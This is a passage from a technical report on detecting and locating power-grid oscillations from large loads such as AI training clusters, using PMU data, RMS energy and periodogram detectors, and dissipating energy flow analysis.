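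Meier attributes the Texas oscillation to old firmware on some of the site's equipment, not to the computing workload. ERCOT limited the load until the owner updated the firmware. Fan, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Real-World 23-Hz Oscillations Caused by Large Electronic Loads*, later modeled the event as a feedback problem and reproduced it in a detailed simulation that closely matched the fault recorder's data.

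### Attenuation by the PMU's filters

A PMU can also report the right frequency with too small a swing. When the size of a 60 Hz wave rises and falls at a slower frequency Δ*f*, the waveform contains two extra components, called sidebands, on either side of 60 Hz:

$$[1+k\cos(2\pi\Delta f\,t)]\cos(2\pi f_0 t) = \cos(2\pi f_0 t) + \tfrac{k}{2}\cos(2\pi(f_0+\Delta f)t) + \tfrac{k}{2}\cos(2\pi(f_0-\Delta f)t)$$

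Here *f*₀ is 60 Hz and *k* is the depth of the swing as a fraction of the wave's normal size. A 10 Hz oscillation puts sidebands at 50 and 70 Hz. The PMU's filter keeps the 60 Hz component and suppresses frequencies far from it, so it also shrinks the sidebands. If the filter multiplies their amplitude by *W*, the PMU reports a swing of depth *Wk* instead of *k*.

The international standard for PMUs limits this error only for slow oscillations. P-class PMUs, which respond quickly, must stay within 3% of the true phasor for oscillations up to 2 Hz. M-class PMUs, which reject unwanted frequencies more strongly, must do so for oscillations up to 5 Hz. Raising the reporting rate from 30 to 60 frames per second does not extend either limit. The 3% also refers to the whole signal, and a participant in a NASPI webinar (2026) pointed out that an oscillation is often less than 1% of that signal.

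Chatterjee and colleagues tested how a commercial PMU behaves beyond these limits. A simulator generated waveforms with an oscillation of known size, an amplifier raised them to the voltage the PMU is designed to measure, and the researchers compared the PMU's output with the original waveforms. They tested it in both classes and at two reporting rates.

| Oscillation | 30 frames, P-class | 30 frames, M-class | 60 frames, P-class | 60 frames, M-class |
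|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Hz | no loss | no loss | no loss | no loss |
| 8 Hz | minimal loss | larger loss than P-class | 9% loss | 9% loss |
| 15 Hz | not visible | not visible | noticeable loss | larger loss than P-class |
| 27 Hz | not visible | not visible | 72% loss | nearly 100% loss |

The M-class setting did worse at high frequencies, despite its wider guaranteed range, because its filter cuts off more sharply beyond that range. Results also vary between devices. In the same report, the standard's own M-class filter at 60 frames per second removed about 80% of a simulated 20 Hz oscillation, while one filter option in a PMU from Arbiter Systems has almost no effect up to 10 Hz.

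These losses hardly matter for the slow cycle of a training run. With a 2.5-second iteration, the fundamental and the next four harmonics all lie between 0.4 and 2 Hz, where both PMU classes are accurate. A one-second iteration has third and fifth harmonics at 3 and 5 Hz, so an M-class PMU is the safer choice for comparing their strengths.

Data can mislead even below the aliasing limit if there are few frames per cycle. Aminifar (2026), in *Impact Of PMU Reporting Rate on Oscillation Monitoring*, tested oscillations of 2 to 15 Hz and found that the reported oscillation could turn into a sawtooth, with peaks far from their true values. At 30 frames per second, a 14 Hz oscillation gets only about two frames per cycle, which rarely coincide with its peaks. ERCOT (2026) lists a real data center oscillation in this range, at 14.7 to 14.8 Hz on Dominion's system.

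Underestimating a swing can make a site appear to comply with a limit it breaks. Chatterjee and colleagues simulated a 20 Hz swing of 4.8 MW and checked it against the Long Island Power Authority's proposed 3.5 MW limit for large loads. The waveform data showed the violation, but the swing measured by a simulated PMU stayed below the limit even at 120 frames per second. At 1 Hz, both kinds of data gave the same result. The authority's rule requires waveform data with at least 600 samples per second.

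Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Synchrophasor Attenuation Preclude Detection of High-Frequency Oscillations?*, object that an oscillation can appear smaller than it is in PMU data and still be detectable. The PMU's filter shrinks the background noise at a given frequency by the same factor as the oscillation, so the oscillation stands out as clearly as before. In their simulations, a detector that examined each frequency separately found an 8 Hz oscillation almost every time. A detector that added up all the energy between 1 and 15 Hz found it less than 20% of the time, because the filter had weakened the oscillation more than the noise at lower frequencies.

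The argument fails where the filter blocks a frequency completely. For the simulated PMU, this happened at multiples of 10 Hz, where detection was no better than chance. The proof also considers only noise that passes through the filter. The filter does not reduce noise that enters later, such as when the PMU rounds its results, so a very weak oscillation could still be lost in that noise. PMU data can alert an operator to many fast oscillations, but they are a poor basis for judging their size unless someone has measured the filter's effect. Manufacturers seldom publish their filter designs, but a laboratory can work out the correction by feeding known oscillations into the device.

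### Where the sensor sits

*ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs* (Conto, 2025) reports that PMU data from the Texas event showed the oscillation in the current while the voltage stayed stable. The load was drawing about 320 MW and the grid held the voltage nearly constant, so a 50 MW swing changed the load's current by about 16%. A PMU that measured only voltage could have missed the oscillation, however fast it sampled.

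A PMU at the point of interconnection can measure the current flowing into the site. Multiplying the current by the voltage and adjusting for the angle between them gives the site's power, and so the size of its power swing in megawatts. In May 2025, ERCOT began requiring PMUs and fault recorders at sites with a peak demand of 75 MW or more (ERCOT, 2025).

Farther up the network, the site's current mixes with that of other customers. Parshall calculates the share of the load that comes from a very small cluster of 16 H100 chips, which draws about 26 kilowatts (kW) including cooling. The cluster makes up about 1% of the peak load on one of the three wires of a typical neighborhood feeder, 0.1% of the load on a 115-kilovolt line, and less than 0.01% on lines of 345 kilovolts and above. A 100 MW swing is easier to see, but its share of the total also shrinks at each higher level of the network.

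Fluctuations in other loads are a bigger obstacle than a meter's rated accuracy, because meters track changes better than absolute values. At the California Institute of Technology, Parshall found that two meters with a rated accuracy of 0.5%, one on each side of a transformer, agreed to within about 0.02% of the load. But at a substation meter with a load of about 1 MW, ordinary equipment caused daytime steps of 30 to 53 kW, enough to hide the small cluster switching on. A steady oscillation is easier to separate from such steps than a single change, since an analyst can average over many cycles.

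A PMU hundreds of miles away records the grid's combined response to every pulsing load and generator, not the site's own current. A single sensor measures only the total of several unknown swings, so it can't separate them, even at a higher sampling rate.

### Frequency recorders on ordinary outlets

Utilities and grid operators own most PMUs and fault recorders. FNET/GridEye, a network run by Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) and the University of Tennessee, does not need access to substations. It has more than 300 recorders across the United States that plug into ordinary 120-volt outlets and take readings many times a second, according to ORNL's *Grid-wide performance monitoring*. The recorders measure frequency, voltage and phase angle, and use satellite time to synchronize their readings.

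These recorders can show a slow oscillation that spreads across a grid, where it is strong, and which regions swing against each other. They cannot show how many megawatts are moving, because the current on a transmission line can't be measured from an outlet. *Measurement-Based Assessment of Decadal Inertia and Primary Frequency Response Trends* (2026), a study of generator failures in the eastern grid, took its frequency data from FNET/GridEye but the size of each loss from NERC's records. The recorders also cannot show which way oscillation energy flows along a line, although frequency and angle alone can sometimes narrow the source to a region.

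Small swings are also hard to see from an outlet. *Frequency Response for Load Loss in the Western Interconnection* (Willis, 2025) reports that three sudden losses of about 1,400 MW of load in 2025 each raised the western grid's frequency by about 0.08 Hz. Scaled proportionally, a 50 MW change would move it by about 0.003 Hz. On the larger eastern grid, the frequency reached 60.092 Hz when about 3,800 MW of load on Dominion's system switched to backup power on July 22, 2026, according to figures cited in *When Gigawatts of Computational Load Disappear* (2026). At that rate, 50 MW would move it by about 0.001 Hz.

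The second generation of FNET/GridEye recorders was accurate to about 0.0005 Hz, so a 50 MW change in the Eastern Interconnection would be barely visible in a single reading. A load that pulses at 0.4 Hz would usually move the grid's frequency even less, because it reverses every 1.25 seconds, before the grid has fully responded. Resonance can make the swing much larger, and a long recording can reveal a steady oscillation that is hard to see in a single reading. But a large cluster may still be pulsing somewhere on the grid even if the recorders show no oscillation.

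Voltage gives a better idea of where a disturbance started. Ting, a company that sells plug-in sensors for homes, describes a sudden 3 GW drop in data center demand that disturbed frequency and voltage across the eastern grid within seconds. The largest voltage swings stayed in Virginia and Maryland. That was a single drop many times larger than a training cluster's swings, so a sensor would probably have to be much closer to the cluster to detect them.

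### The minimum measurement for each question

| Question | Minimum measurement |
|---|---|
| Does a site draw a large, steady load day and night? | Smart-meter readings every 15 to 60 minutes |
| Is a slow oscillation spreading across the grid? | A few PMUs, or outlet recorders if the swing is large enough |
| How many megawatts does a site swing by, below 2 Hz? | A PMU of either class that measures voltage and current at the point of interconnection |
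| How strong are the site's harmonics between 2 and 5 Hz? | The same, with an M-class PMU |
| Is there any oscillation above 5 Hz? | A PMU with at least 60 frames per second for a first alert, and waveforms to rule one out |
| What are the true frequency and size of an oscillation above 5 Hz? | Voltage and current waveforms from the site, with at least 600 samples per second |
| Which way does the oscillation energy flow? | Synchronized voltage and current measurements on the lines in question |

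## Detecting a sustained oscillation in the data

The power on a transmission line fluctuates constantly because customers switch equipment on and off, the wind changes and generators respond. Engineers call these random fluctuations ambient noise. To find an oscillation in the noise, an analyst cleans the data, chooses signals and tests them for a component that repeats at a steady rate. The analyst then works out whether the oscillation is forced or natural. In a control room, software raises an alarm if the oscillation is large enough and lasts long enough.

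The test reduces a stretch of data to a single number and compares it with a threshold. *Power System Oscillatory Behaviors* (Follum, Tuffner and colleagues, 2017) explains that a high threshold causes missed oscillations, a low one causes false alarms, and no setting avoids both. Comparing two detectors fairly therefore means setting them to the same false-alarm rate and counting how many oscillations each finds.

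### Cleaning the data and choosing signals

NERC advises analysts to remove readings that the PMU marks as bad, then values that are frozen or outside a plausible range. *Forced Oscillation Detection and Analysis with the DISAT Application* (Follum and Tuffner, 2016) describes a stricter rule in DISAT, a prototype PNNL tested on data from the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), the federal agency that runs much of the Pacific Northwest's transmission grid. DISAT leaves out a whole signal if any of its readings in the period under test are corrupt, because filling the gaps can create a false oscillation. In one case the filter failed, and two bursts of missing data within a minute caused a false detection, which was obvious in a plot of the raw data.

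The best signal for studying a particular site is the power flowing into it at the point of interconnection. For a natural mode, NERC recommends the difference between measurements from two distant places. In its example from the western grid, two places swing in nearly opposite directions in a mode at about 0.25 Hz. Subtracting one place's frequency from the other's cancels the changes they share and makes the mode stand out. An analyst who suspects a forced oscillation close in frequency to a natural mode needs both kinds of signal.

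### The RMS energy detector

The most common detector in American control rooms measures how much a signal fluctuates within a range of frequencies. A filter first keeps only that range, or band. The software then squares the filtered signal *x_b*, averages the squares over a moving window and takes the square root:

$$E = \sqrt{\overline{x_b^2}}$$

The result is the root-mean-square (RMS) energy. Despite the name, it has the same units as the signal, such as megawatts. A sine wave with an amplitude of 10 MW has an RMS energy of 7.1 MW.

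*Implementation and Operating Experience with Oscillation Detection Application at Bonneville Power Administration* (Kosterev, Burns and colleagues, 2016) describes a version with four bands. The table adds the training iterations that would fall in each band.

| Band | Usual causes | Iteration time of a training load |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01–0.15 Hz | turbine governors and plant controllers | more than 6.7 seconds |
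| 0.15–1 Hz | inter-area modes and some plant oscillations | 1 to 6.7 seconds |
| 1–5 Hz | local modes and generator controls | 0.2 to 1 second |
| above 5 Hz | turbine shafts and fast electronic controls | less than 0.2 seconds |

The filter responds within 12 seconds to oscillations between 0.15 and 1 Hz and within 6 seconds to those between 1 and 5 Hz, but it can take 200 seconds in the slowest band. A load with a 2.5-second iteration would raise the energy in two bands, because its fundamental frequency is 0.4 Hz and its third harmonic is 1.2 Hz.

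Because the detector adds up everything in the band, it does not need a steady frequency, but it also cannot give the exact frequency and reacts to changes that are not oscillations. Early versions at BPA raised false alarms when operators ramped the power on a large direct-current line, until engineers redesigned the slowest filter. In May 2016, a power plant's output jumped erratically for more than an hour and set off an alarm in the same band, although the jumps did not repeat in a regular pattern. That alarm was still useful because the plant had a control fault.

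Operators usually set the threshold from at least three months of past data. They calculate the average energy in ordinary conditions and add three standard deviations for a warning or four for a more serious alarm. *A Statistics-Based Threshold for the RMS-Energy Oscillation Detector* (2021) criticizes these thresholds for relying largely on engineering judgment, which can differ a lot between organizations. *A Novel Method for Setting Meaningful Thresholds for RMS-Energy Oscillation Detectors* (2024) adds that they often cause nuisance alarms, which engineers have to remove by manual tuning.

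An alternative starts from the size of oscillation that operators care about. In *Setting Thresholds for the RMS-Energy Oscillation Detector*, Follum (2025) took 48 hours of a utility's data and fitted a statistical model to the noise in every 20-minute window. Follum used each model to generate 100 artificial recordings with similar noise, added oscillations of known size, and counted how often the detector would respond. The user then chooses a nuisance size, such as 3 MW, and the highest acceptable chance that an oscillation of that size will trigger an alarm, such as 0.1%. With those settings, the detector would catch about half of all 7 MW oscillations on one of the utility's signals, 90% at 9 MW and 99.9% at 12 MW. On another signal, the same detection rates required oscillations of 9, 11 and 15 MW.

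A large cluster's pulsing would be easy to detect at its own point of interconnection, where the example cluster's 64 MW fundamental has an RMS energy of 45 MW. But on a line far from the site, the remaining swing could be smaller than the nuisance size.

### The periodogram test

A periodogram shows how strongly a record fluctuates at each frequency. For a signal *x*(*t*) that lasts *T* seconds, it is

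$$P(f) = \frac{2}{T}\left|\int_0^T x(t)\,e^{-j2\pi ft}\,dt\right|^2$$

The integral compares the signal with a wave of frequency *f*. A steady oscillation at that frequency stays in step with the wave, so its contribution keeps growing, while random noise mostly cancels out. In the periodogram, a sine of amplitude *A* therefore produces a narrow peak, or line, of height *A*²*T*/2. The noise stays on average at its spectral density *S*, the noise power per hertz, however long the record is. The height of the line relative to the noise is

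$$\frac{A^2T}{2S}$$

Noise can also produce a high peak by chance. The probability that noise alone exceeds *z* times its average at a given frequency is e^(−*z*), so a false-alarm chance of *p* per frequency requires a threshold of −ln(*p*) times that average.

Suppose a cluster's power swing produces a 1 MW oscillation on a distant transmission line, where the noise has a density of 20 MW² per hertz. These values are illustrative. In a 10-minute record, the oscillation's spectral peak is 1² × 600 / (2 × 20) = 15 times the noise level. This exceeds the threshold of 9.2, which gives a false-alarm chance of 0.0001 at each frequency. Because noise can also lower the peak, the oscillation would be detected about 90% of the time.

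| Record length | Height of a 1 MW line relative to the noise | Amplitude that reaches a threshold of 9.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.5 | 2.5 MW |
| 10 minutes | 15 | 0.8 MW |
| 1 hour | 90 | 0.3 MW |

The RMS energy detector would almost certainly miss this oscillation. Between 0.15 and 1 Hz, the noise in the example has an RMS energy of 4.12 MW, and the oscillation raises it only to 4.18 MW.

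The false-alarm chance of 0.0001 applies to each frequency in the search. A 10-minute record separates frequencies 1/600 Hz apart, so a search from 0.1 to 2 Hz tests 1,140 frequencies. Noise alone would cause about 16 false alarms a day on each signal. Reducing that to one a month requires a threshold of 15.4, which the 1 MW oscillation would pass only about half the time in a 10-minute record but almost always in a 30-minute record.

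Real noise is stronger at some frequencies than at others, particularly near the natural modes. With the same threshold at every frequency, an ordinary mode could set off the alarm. *Detection of Periodic Forced Oscillations in Power Systems* (Follum and Pierre, 2016) therefore varies the threshold with frequency. It also tests several lengths of data, so that the chance of detection grows as an oscillation continues. *Detection of Periodic Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Using Multitaper Approach* uses only the measurements under test, so it needs no separate estimate of the ordinary noise. *A Multi-Channel Method for Detecting Periodic Forced Oscillations in Power Systems* adds the scaled periodograms of several signals and adjusts the threshold for the noise they share, which improves on testing one signal.

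DISAT includes a multi-channel periodogram detector. Follum and Tuffner found that it could detect very small oscillations with very few false alarms, but it needs several minutes of data and shows only imprecisely when an oscillation starts and stops. Missing data and sudden events, such as a generator trip, can also trigger it.

### Coherence methods

Another group of detectors uses coherence, the 0-to-1 measure of similarity that Ko and Zhu applied to data center demand. For signals *x* and *y*, it is

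$$C(f) = \frac{|S_{xy}(f)|^2}{S_{xx}(f)\,S_{yy}(f)}$$

*S_xy* is the part of the spectrum the two signals share, and *S_xx* and *S_yy* are the spectra of the individual signals. The software estimates all three by averaging over several short segments of data. Local noise at two distant substations is mostly unrelated, so the coherence is usually low. A forced oscillation that reaches both substations raises the coherence at one frequency. An inter-area mode can also raise it, because such a mode makes distant places swing together.

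Self-coherence needs only one signal, which it compares with a delayed copy of itself. Random noise soon stops resembling its own past, but a steady oscillation does not. A poorly damped mode can cause a false detection if the delay is short, because a swing that takes 50 seconds to die away still resembles itself 10 seconds later.

Self-coherence works best on short windows, so it reacts faster than the periodogram and gives better start and stop times, but it is less sensitive. With the example's illustrative noise and 10-second segments, a 1 MW oscillation has a self-coherence of only about 0.04, while a 10 MW oscillation reaches 0.92. Follum and Tuffner suggest self-coherence for users who care mainly about large oscillations. DISAT runs it alongside the periodogram, which can find the small ones.

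### What changes for a training load

The periodogram works best when the frequency is constant. In a 10-minute record, a load with a 2.5-second iteration produces a single sharp line only if its average iteration time drifts by less than about 10 milliseconds. With more drift, the energy spreads over neighboring frequencies. If it splits evenly between two, the 1 MW line falls from 15 times the noise to 7.5 times the noise at each, below the threshold of 9.2.

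Random variation between iterations also spreads the line. If iteration times vary independently by 1%, the line in the example falls only from 15 to about 13. At the 10% variation that Ko and Zhu assumed, it falls to 0.6 and disappears in the noise. Near the site, where the swing is tens of megawatts, the peak would still be clear. A longer record does not make such a wide peak taller, so the analyst must add up the energy over a range of frequencies, which brings in more noise. Follum and colleagues noted in 2017 that methods for detecting forcing without a distinct period, which some hydroelectric units produce, were not yet well established.

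Including harmonics in the test makes detection easier. A job that computes 80% of the time has a second harmonic 0.81 times as large as the fundamental and a third 0.54 times as large. If the grid passes all three equally and the noise is the same at each frequency, their heights in the example are 15, 9.8 and 4.4. Comparing their sum, 29, with a threshold of 13.9 keeps the false-alarm chance the same and raises the probability of detection from about 90% to over 99%. *Detection of Periodic Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Incorporating Harmonic Information* (2019) reports a significant improvement from this approach.

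Checkpoints and failures also interrupt the pulsing. If the example load pulses for only half of the 10-minute record, its line falls to a quarter of its height, about 4. If it pulses throughout but restarts out of step halfway, the two halves can cancel. The analyst can avoid this by calculating a separate periodogram for each half and adding the results. The line then totals 15 on average, still above the threshold of 11.8.

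*Rapid and Accurate Changepoint Detection of Power System Forced Oscillations* (Dosiek, Karn and Liu, 2026) describes an algorithm that estimates when an oscillation starts and stops by dividing a recording at the points where its behavior changes. Some apparent breaks in an oscillation are not real. In one hour of BPA data, DISAT reported the same oscillation five times, but a plot of all the test values showed that it had continued throughout and only dipped below the threshold. An analyst who took each gap for a checkpoint or a failure would get the job's schedule wrong.

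If a very long run makes a cluster pulse steadily during the three months when engineers measure ordinary conditions, the oscillation becomes part of the baseline and raises the detection threshold. NERC's procedure reduces this risk by having analysts search the archive for oscillations before they set the thresholds.

### Deciding whether the oscillation is forced

All these detectors can respond to either a forced oscillation or a natural mode that has lost its damping. Follum and colleagues measured how much a forced oscillation can distort the estimates from damping software, using a simulated grid with a mode at 0.4 Hz and 7% damping. A standard method estimated the damping at 7.7% from 10 minutes of ordinary noise. They then added a small forced oscillation at 0.385 Hz, and the estimate dropped to 4.2%, although the mode had not changed. The 2015 alarm at Peak Reliability had the same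 cause.

The strongest test looks for two peaks in the spectrum, one from the steady oscillation and one from a well-damped mode near it. A mode with 5% damping at 0.4 Hz forms a broad hump about 0.04 Hz wide, while a steady forced oscillation in a 10-minute record forms a line less than 0.002 Hz wide. The record must be long enough to separate the two. In the Peak case, this requires more than two minutes of data because the generator and the mode were only 0.008 Hz apart. The test fails when the line is so strong that it hides the mode, or when the mode has so little damping that it is nearly as narrow as the line. It can also fail when a training load is irregular. With 10% variation between iterations, a load at 0.4 Hz would produce a peak about 0.025 Hz wide, the same width as a mode with 3% damping.

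Harmonics are the other main clue. In one event that NERC shows, an oscillation at 0.28 Hz also had peaks at 0.56, 0.84 and 1.12 Hz. But a grid's own controls can also sustain an oscillation, called a limit cycle, without any outside pulse. A limit cycle can look like a forced oscillation, harmonics included, but it depends on the stability of the grid, so the remedy may be different.

If the mode's damping has declined gradually before the oscillation appears, NERC considers the oscillation likely to be natural. Calm grid conditions are a less useful clue for training loads, because a cluster can also pulse when the grid is stressed. The steadiness of the frequency is limited evidence, because a forced oscillation's frequency can vary. NERC reports that the frequency of the 2016 forced oscillation from the Grand Gulf nuclear plant varied between 0.22 and 0.28 Hz.

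*A Periodogram-Based Method to Identify Forced and Natural Oscillations Using PMUs* (Tang and Wang, 2019) proposes using the shape of the power spectrum to distinguish forced from natural oscillations. The method worked in simulations even when the forcing frequency was close to a natural frequency. When NERC reviewed control-room tools in 2021, commercial software that could classify a sustained oscillation was not yet widely available.

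### Alarms in the West and New England

BPA has run the RMS energy detector in its control room since 2013. It monitors power plants, major lines and a direct-current link to Southern California, and shows each PMU on a map with its four frequency bands. If the energy in a band stays above the threshold for several minutes, the band turns red. If one PMU alarms, the operator calls the staff at that location. If several alarm, the oscillation has spread, and the operator may confer with the reliability coordinator.

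In October 2014, this system detected a 0.38 Hz oscillation at a hydroelectric plant. The frequency was within the range of the large western modes, but the alarm was local. The plant's operators had not noticed that water was swirling unevenly through a turbine, and the oscillation stopped when they raised the output. In February 2014, seven PMUs detected a 140 MW swing at 1.2 Hz from a plant in central Oregon that had no PMU of its own. Badly crimped wires had given the plant's controls a false reading. The operator did not know that the unit's output was oscillating and shut it down because the wires had started a fire.

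Peak Reliability used fast frequency-domain decomposition, which combines the spectra of many signals into a single curve and estimates damping from the sharpness of each peak. A forced oscillation therefore appears as a mode with almost no damping. The method needs no baseline study. Peak used it to monitor more than a thousand signals, updating the estimates every 10 seconds, and detected hundreds of sustained oscillations. After the 2015 false warning, developers also created tools to keep forced oscillations from distorting damping estimates, according to NERC.

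Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator that also monitors the western grid, uses that distortion to detect oscillations. A forced oscillation near a mode can push the software's damping estimate to between 0 and 3%. If the energy also rises above its usual level, the operator knows that an oscillation involves that mode, but still has to determine whether it is forced. The operator also has a separate energy detector, which waits a minute or two before sending an alert.

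ISO New England uses PhasorPoint, a commercial program that estimates the size, frequency and damping of oscillations between 0.05 and 4 Hz and has separate thresholds for each part of that range. Its alarm calculation uses the latest three minutes of data and updates every five seconds. *Online Oscillations Analysis at ISO New England* (Maslennikov, 2022) reports more than 1,200 alerts and alarms since 2017, or about 20 a month. Some came from bad PMU data, which a later step filters out. Almost all the sustained oscillations were forced, and they came from generators. The operator searches for the source in the same way whether an oscillation is forced or natural, so it does not have to determine which kind it is before acting.

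At American Electric Power, a utility with close to 400 PMUs, about half of the PhasorPoint alarms were false until 2020, when engineers reset the thresholds using the size and decay time of past oscillations. The share then fell to about 6% in Texas and below 5% in the utility's other two regions. For one PMU in Texas, the new alarm levels were 3.25 MW and a decay time of 66 seconds. A control room needs settings that exclude small oscillations, because someone has to respond to each alarm. An analyst searching archived data for a faint signal from AI training can use longer records and lower thresholds, and check the candidates by hand.

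Much of this monitoring is still voluntary for operators. Follum reports in *NASPI Update* that an industry task force is preparing a request for a NERC standard that would require real-time stability monitoring.

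## Tracing the source with dissipating energy flow

After an oscillation triggers an alarm, the operator has to find its source. The dissipating energy flow (DEF) method follows the oscillation's energy instead of looking for the largest swing. Damping removes energy in every cycle, so if an oscillation does not fade, something must be replacing the lost energy. DEF calculates which way this energy flows along each measured line, and the operator can follow those directions back to the source.

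### The formula for one line

According to Follum, Yin and Betzsold (2020), in *Regional Oscillation Source Localization Implementation in the ESAMS Tool*, Chen, Min and Hu proposed the method in 2013, and Maslennikov, Wang and Litvinov adapted it to real PMU data in 2017. For a line from bus *i* to bus *j*, with a PMU at bus *i*, the energy is

$$W_{ij} = \int \left(2\pi\,\Delta P_{ij}\,\Delta f_i\,dt + \Delta Q_{ij}\,\frac{d(\Delta V_i)}{V_i}\right)$$

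*W_ij* is the oscillation energy that has moved from *i* toward *j* by time *t*. Δ marks the oscillating part of a measurement, with its average removed. *P_ij* is the active power flowing from bus *i* into the line. *Q_ij* is the corresponding reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of equipment and strongly affects voltage. *f_i* and *V_i* are the frequency, in hertz, and the voltage at bus *i*.

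The first term works like pushing a swing, where a push adds energy if it goes the way the swing is moving. When bus *i* sends out more power than average while its frequency is above average, energy moves toward *j*. Half a cycle later both are below average, so the product of their deviations is positive again. The second term does the same for reactive power and voltage.

*W_ij* fluctuates within each cycle but follows a straight line over many cycles. The slope, called the DE coefficient, is the rate at which energy flows. A positive slope means the source is on bus *i*'s side, and a negative slope means it is on bus *j*'s. When a plant's output is measured, a positive slope means the plant is a source and a negative slope means it is a sink. Maslennikov and Litvinov (2017), in *Oscillation Source Locating Tool at ISO New England*, compare this energy flow with ordinary power, which flows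 from generators to loads.

For a pure sine wave, Follum, Yin and Betzsold reduce the integral to amplitudes and phases. In hertz, their result becomes

$$DE = \pi A_P A_f \cos(\varphi_P-\varphi_f) + \pi F A_Q \frac{A_V}{V}\sin(\varphi_Q-\varphi_V)$$

where *F* is the oscillation's frequency and each *A* and φ is the amplitude and phase of the measurement in its subscript. The cosine is 1 when power and frequency swing in step and zero when they are a quarter of a cycle apart. A very large power swing can therefore carry almost no energy.

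### From an alarm to a suspect

Maslennikov, Luo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Oscillation Management at ISO New England*, describe how the operator's software turns raw PMU data into a location:

1. It finds the oscillation's frequency in the spectrum of the data and selects a stretch in which the oscillation is strong.
2. It filters every signal to keep only frequencies within 10% of the oscillation's. For a 0.4 Hz swing, these are 0.36 to 0.44 Hz. The formula needs deviations from a steady state, and a real grid never has one, so the filter has to remove the slow drift.
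3. It throws away both ends of the filtered data, which the filter distorts, and keeps the middle.
4. It calculates the DE coefficient of every line that has a PMU.
5. It traces the energy back to a generator or substation that sends it out, or to the edge of the monitored area if the energy comes in from a neighbor.

Follum and colleagues avoid the filter by taking the amplitudes and phases directly from a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. This also lets the software examine several frequencies at once. For a training load, it could calculate the energy flow separately for the fundamental and each harmonic. If all the flows traced back to the same site, one load would be the likely cause of the whole pattern.

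The method's precision in locating a source depends on where the PMUs are. A PMU at a plant's point of interconnection can identify the plant, while PMUs on the lines between two utilities can only show which utility's area the energy comes from. In July 2017, a routine test at a New England plant without a PMU set off a 1.13 Hz oscillation. The energy flow on the surrounding 345-kilovolt lines narrowed the search to a few plants, including the source.

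DEF may fail to locate the source if there are too few measurements around it. *An Online Data-Driven Method to Locate Forced Oscillation Sources from Power Plants* (2022) tested DEF on a simulated grid with measurements at every generator except the source. None of the measured generators sent out energy, so the method could not identify the source. When an operator sees only sinks, the source may be a plant or load that has no PMU.

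Maslennikov asks for a standard in which positive megawatts always mean power flowing out of the bus, because a PMU with the opposite sign convention makes a source look like a sink.

### A pulsing load on a three-bus grid

Suppose the example cluster, which alternates between 200 and 100 MW, is at bus 3 of a small grid. Lines connect bus 3 to bus 2 and bus 2 to bus 1. Buses 1 and 2 each represent a region with about 30 GW of generators. The two regions swing against each other in a natural mode at 0.4 Hz with 5% damping. Each of the cluster's iterations takes 2.5 seconds, so its load also pulses at exactly 0.4 Hz.

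To keep the arithmetic short, the lines have no resistance and the voltages stay constant, which leaves only the first term of the formula. The example also uses only the fundamental of the cluster's square wave, 64 MW. Solving the equations of motion for the two regions gives these measurements:

| PMU and direction | Average power | Power swing (amplitude) | Frequency swing (amplitude) | Phase difference | DE (MW·rad/s) |
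|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus 3, toward bus 2 | −150 MW | 64 MW | 0.0323 Hz | 0° | +6.5 |
| Bus 2, toward bus 1 | −1,000 MW | 320 MW | 0.0325 Hz | 84.4° | +3.2 |
| Bus 1, toward bus 2 | +1,000 MW | 320 MW | 0.0318 Hz | 95.7° | −3.2 |

On average, power flows from bus 1 through bus 2 to the cluster, but the oscillation energy flows the other way. When the chips stop computing and start communicating, the cluster draws less power than average, which counts as extra power leaving bus 3 in the formula. The frequency at bus 3 is high then, and it is low when the cluster draws more than average. The product of the power and frequency deviations is therefore positive in both cases, and the first row gives π × 64 × 0.0323 = 6.5.

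Of the 6.5 units that reach bus 2, the damping of the generators there absorbs 3.3. The other 3.2 go on to bus 1, where the generators absorb them. Only bus 3 sends out more energy than it receives, so the cluster there is the source, although it produces no power. An ordinary load that draws constant power has a Δ*P* of zero and contributes nothing to the energy flow.

The largest power swing is on the line between the regions, where it is five times the swing at the cluster. Yet this line carries only half as much oscillation energy as flows from the cluster, because its power and frequency are almost a quarter of a cycle apart. The energy calculation for the line is also sensitive to timing errors. If the power readings at bus 2 lagged the frequency readings by 39 milliseconds, slightly more than one frame of a 30-frame-per-second PMU, the calculated energy flow would fall to zero. The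 same error at bus 3 would change the result by only 0.5%.

### ISO New England's automatic service

ISO New England put a prototype of its Oscillation Source Locating software online in September 2017. An alarm from PhasorPoint, the ISO's detection program, starts the calculation without anyone having to look at the raw data. The software writes a short text naming the suspected area, substation or generating unit, which control-room staff and engineers receive by email. The email also includes the oscillation's frequency and size, a plot of the line that caused the alarm, and a grid diagram showing the energy flows. The diagram is most useful when there are too few PMUs for the software to recognize the pattern on its own.

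The software also catches false alarms from bad PMU data. In one case, a PMU's reading of the current's angle had frozen while the grid's frequency was slightly off 60 Hz, so the calculated power seemed to oscillate.

Before the launch, the developers tested the method on a public library of simulated cases, based on a 179-bus model of the western grid with 29 generators. It found the source in all 14 forced cases and all 9 natural ones. It also passed on more than 30 real events from New England and two from WECC. Maslennikov and Litvinov give three examples:

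- On June 15, 2016, a 1.32 Hz oscillation came from a plant with three units running under the same conditions. The energy flow identified the one whose excitation system, which controls a generator's voltage, had failed.
- On October 3, 2016, it traced a slow oscillation of 0.08 Hz to one generator at a combined-cycle plant, which uses both gas and steam turbines.
- On June 17, 2016, a swing of 0.22 to 0.28 Hz lasted 45 minutes. The energy entered New England from New York, and Maslennikov and colleagues put the source 1,200 miles away. This was probably the Grand Gulf event, which had the same range of frequencies.

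*Interconnection-Wide Forced Oscillation Source Location* (Zhu and Farantatos, 2022) lists 14 forced-oscillation cases in the library. Three of them use a rectangular wave, at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 Hz, and in that respect resemble a training load. But the source in all 14 is a generator's exciter, the part of the excitation system that supplies current to its rotor, so the library does not test a pulsing load.

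Maslennikov reports that the service was right every time the true source of an oscillation was known. The published figures do not include the number of such cases, so they do not establish that all of its 1,200 or more results were correct. Still, the record covers years of real data with missing readings, short events and changing frequencies, which simulations often leave out. Other utilities can request the software in writing, and ISO New England decides on each request. *Speeding Up the Dissipating Energy Flow Based Oscillation Source Detection* (2019), written with the operator's participation, shows that a modified version of the method can locate a source from a shorter stretch of data.

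### The oscillation of January 11, 2019

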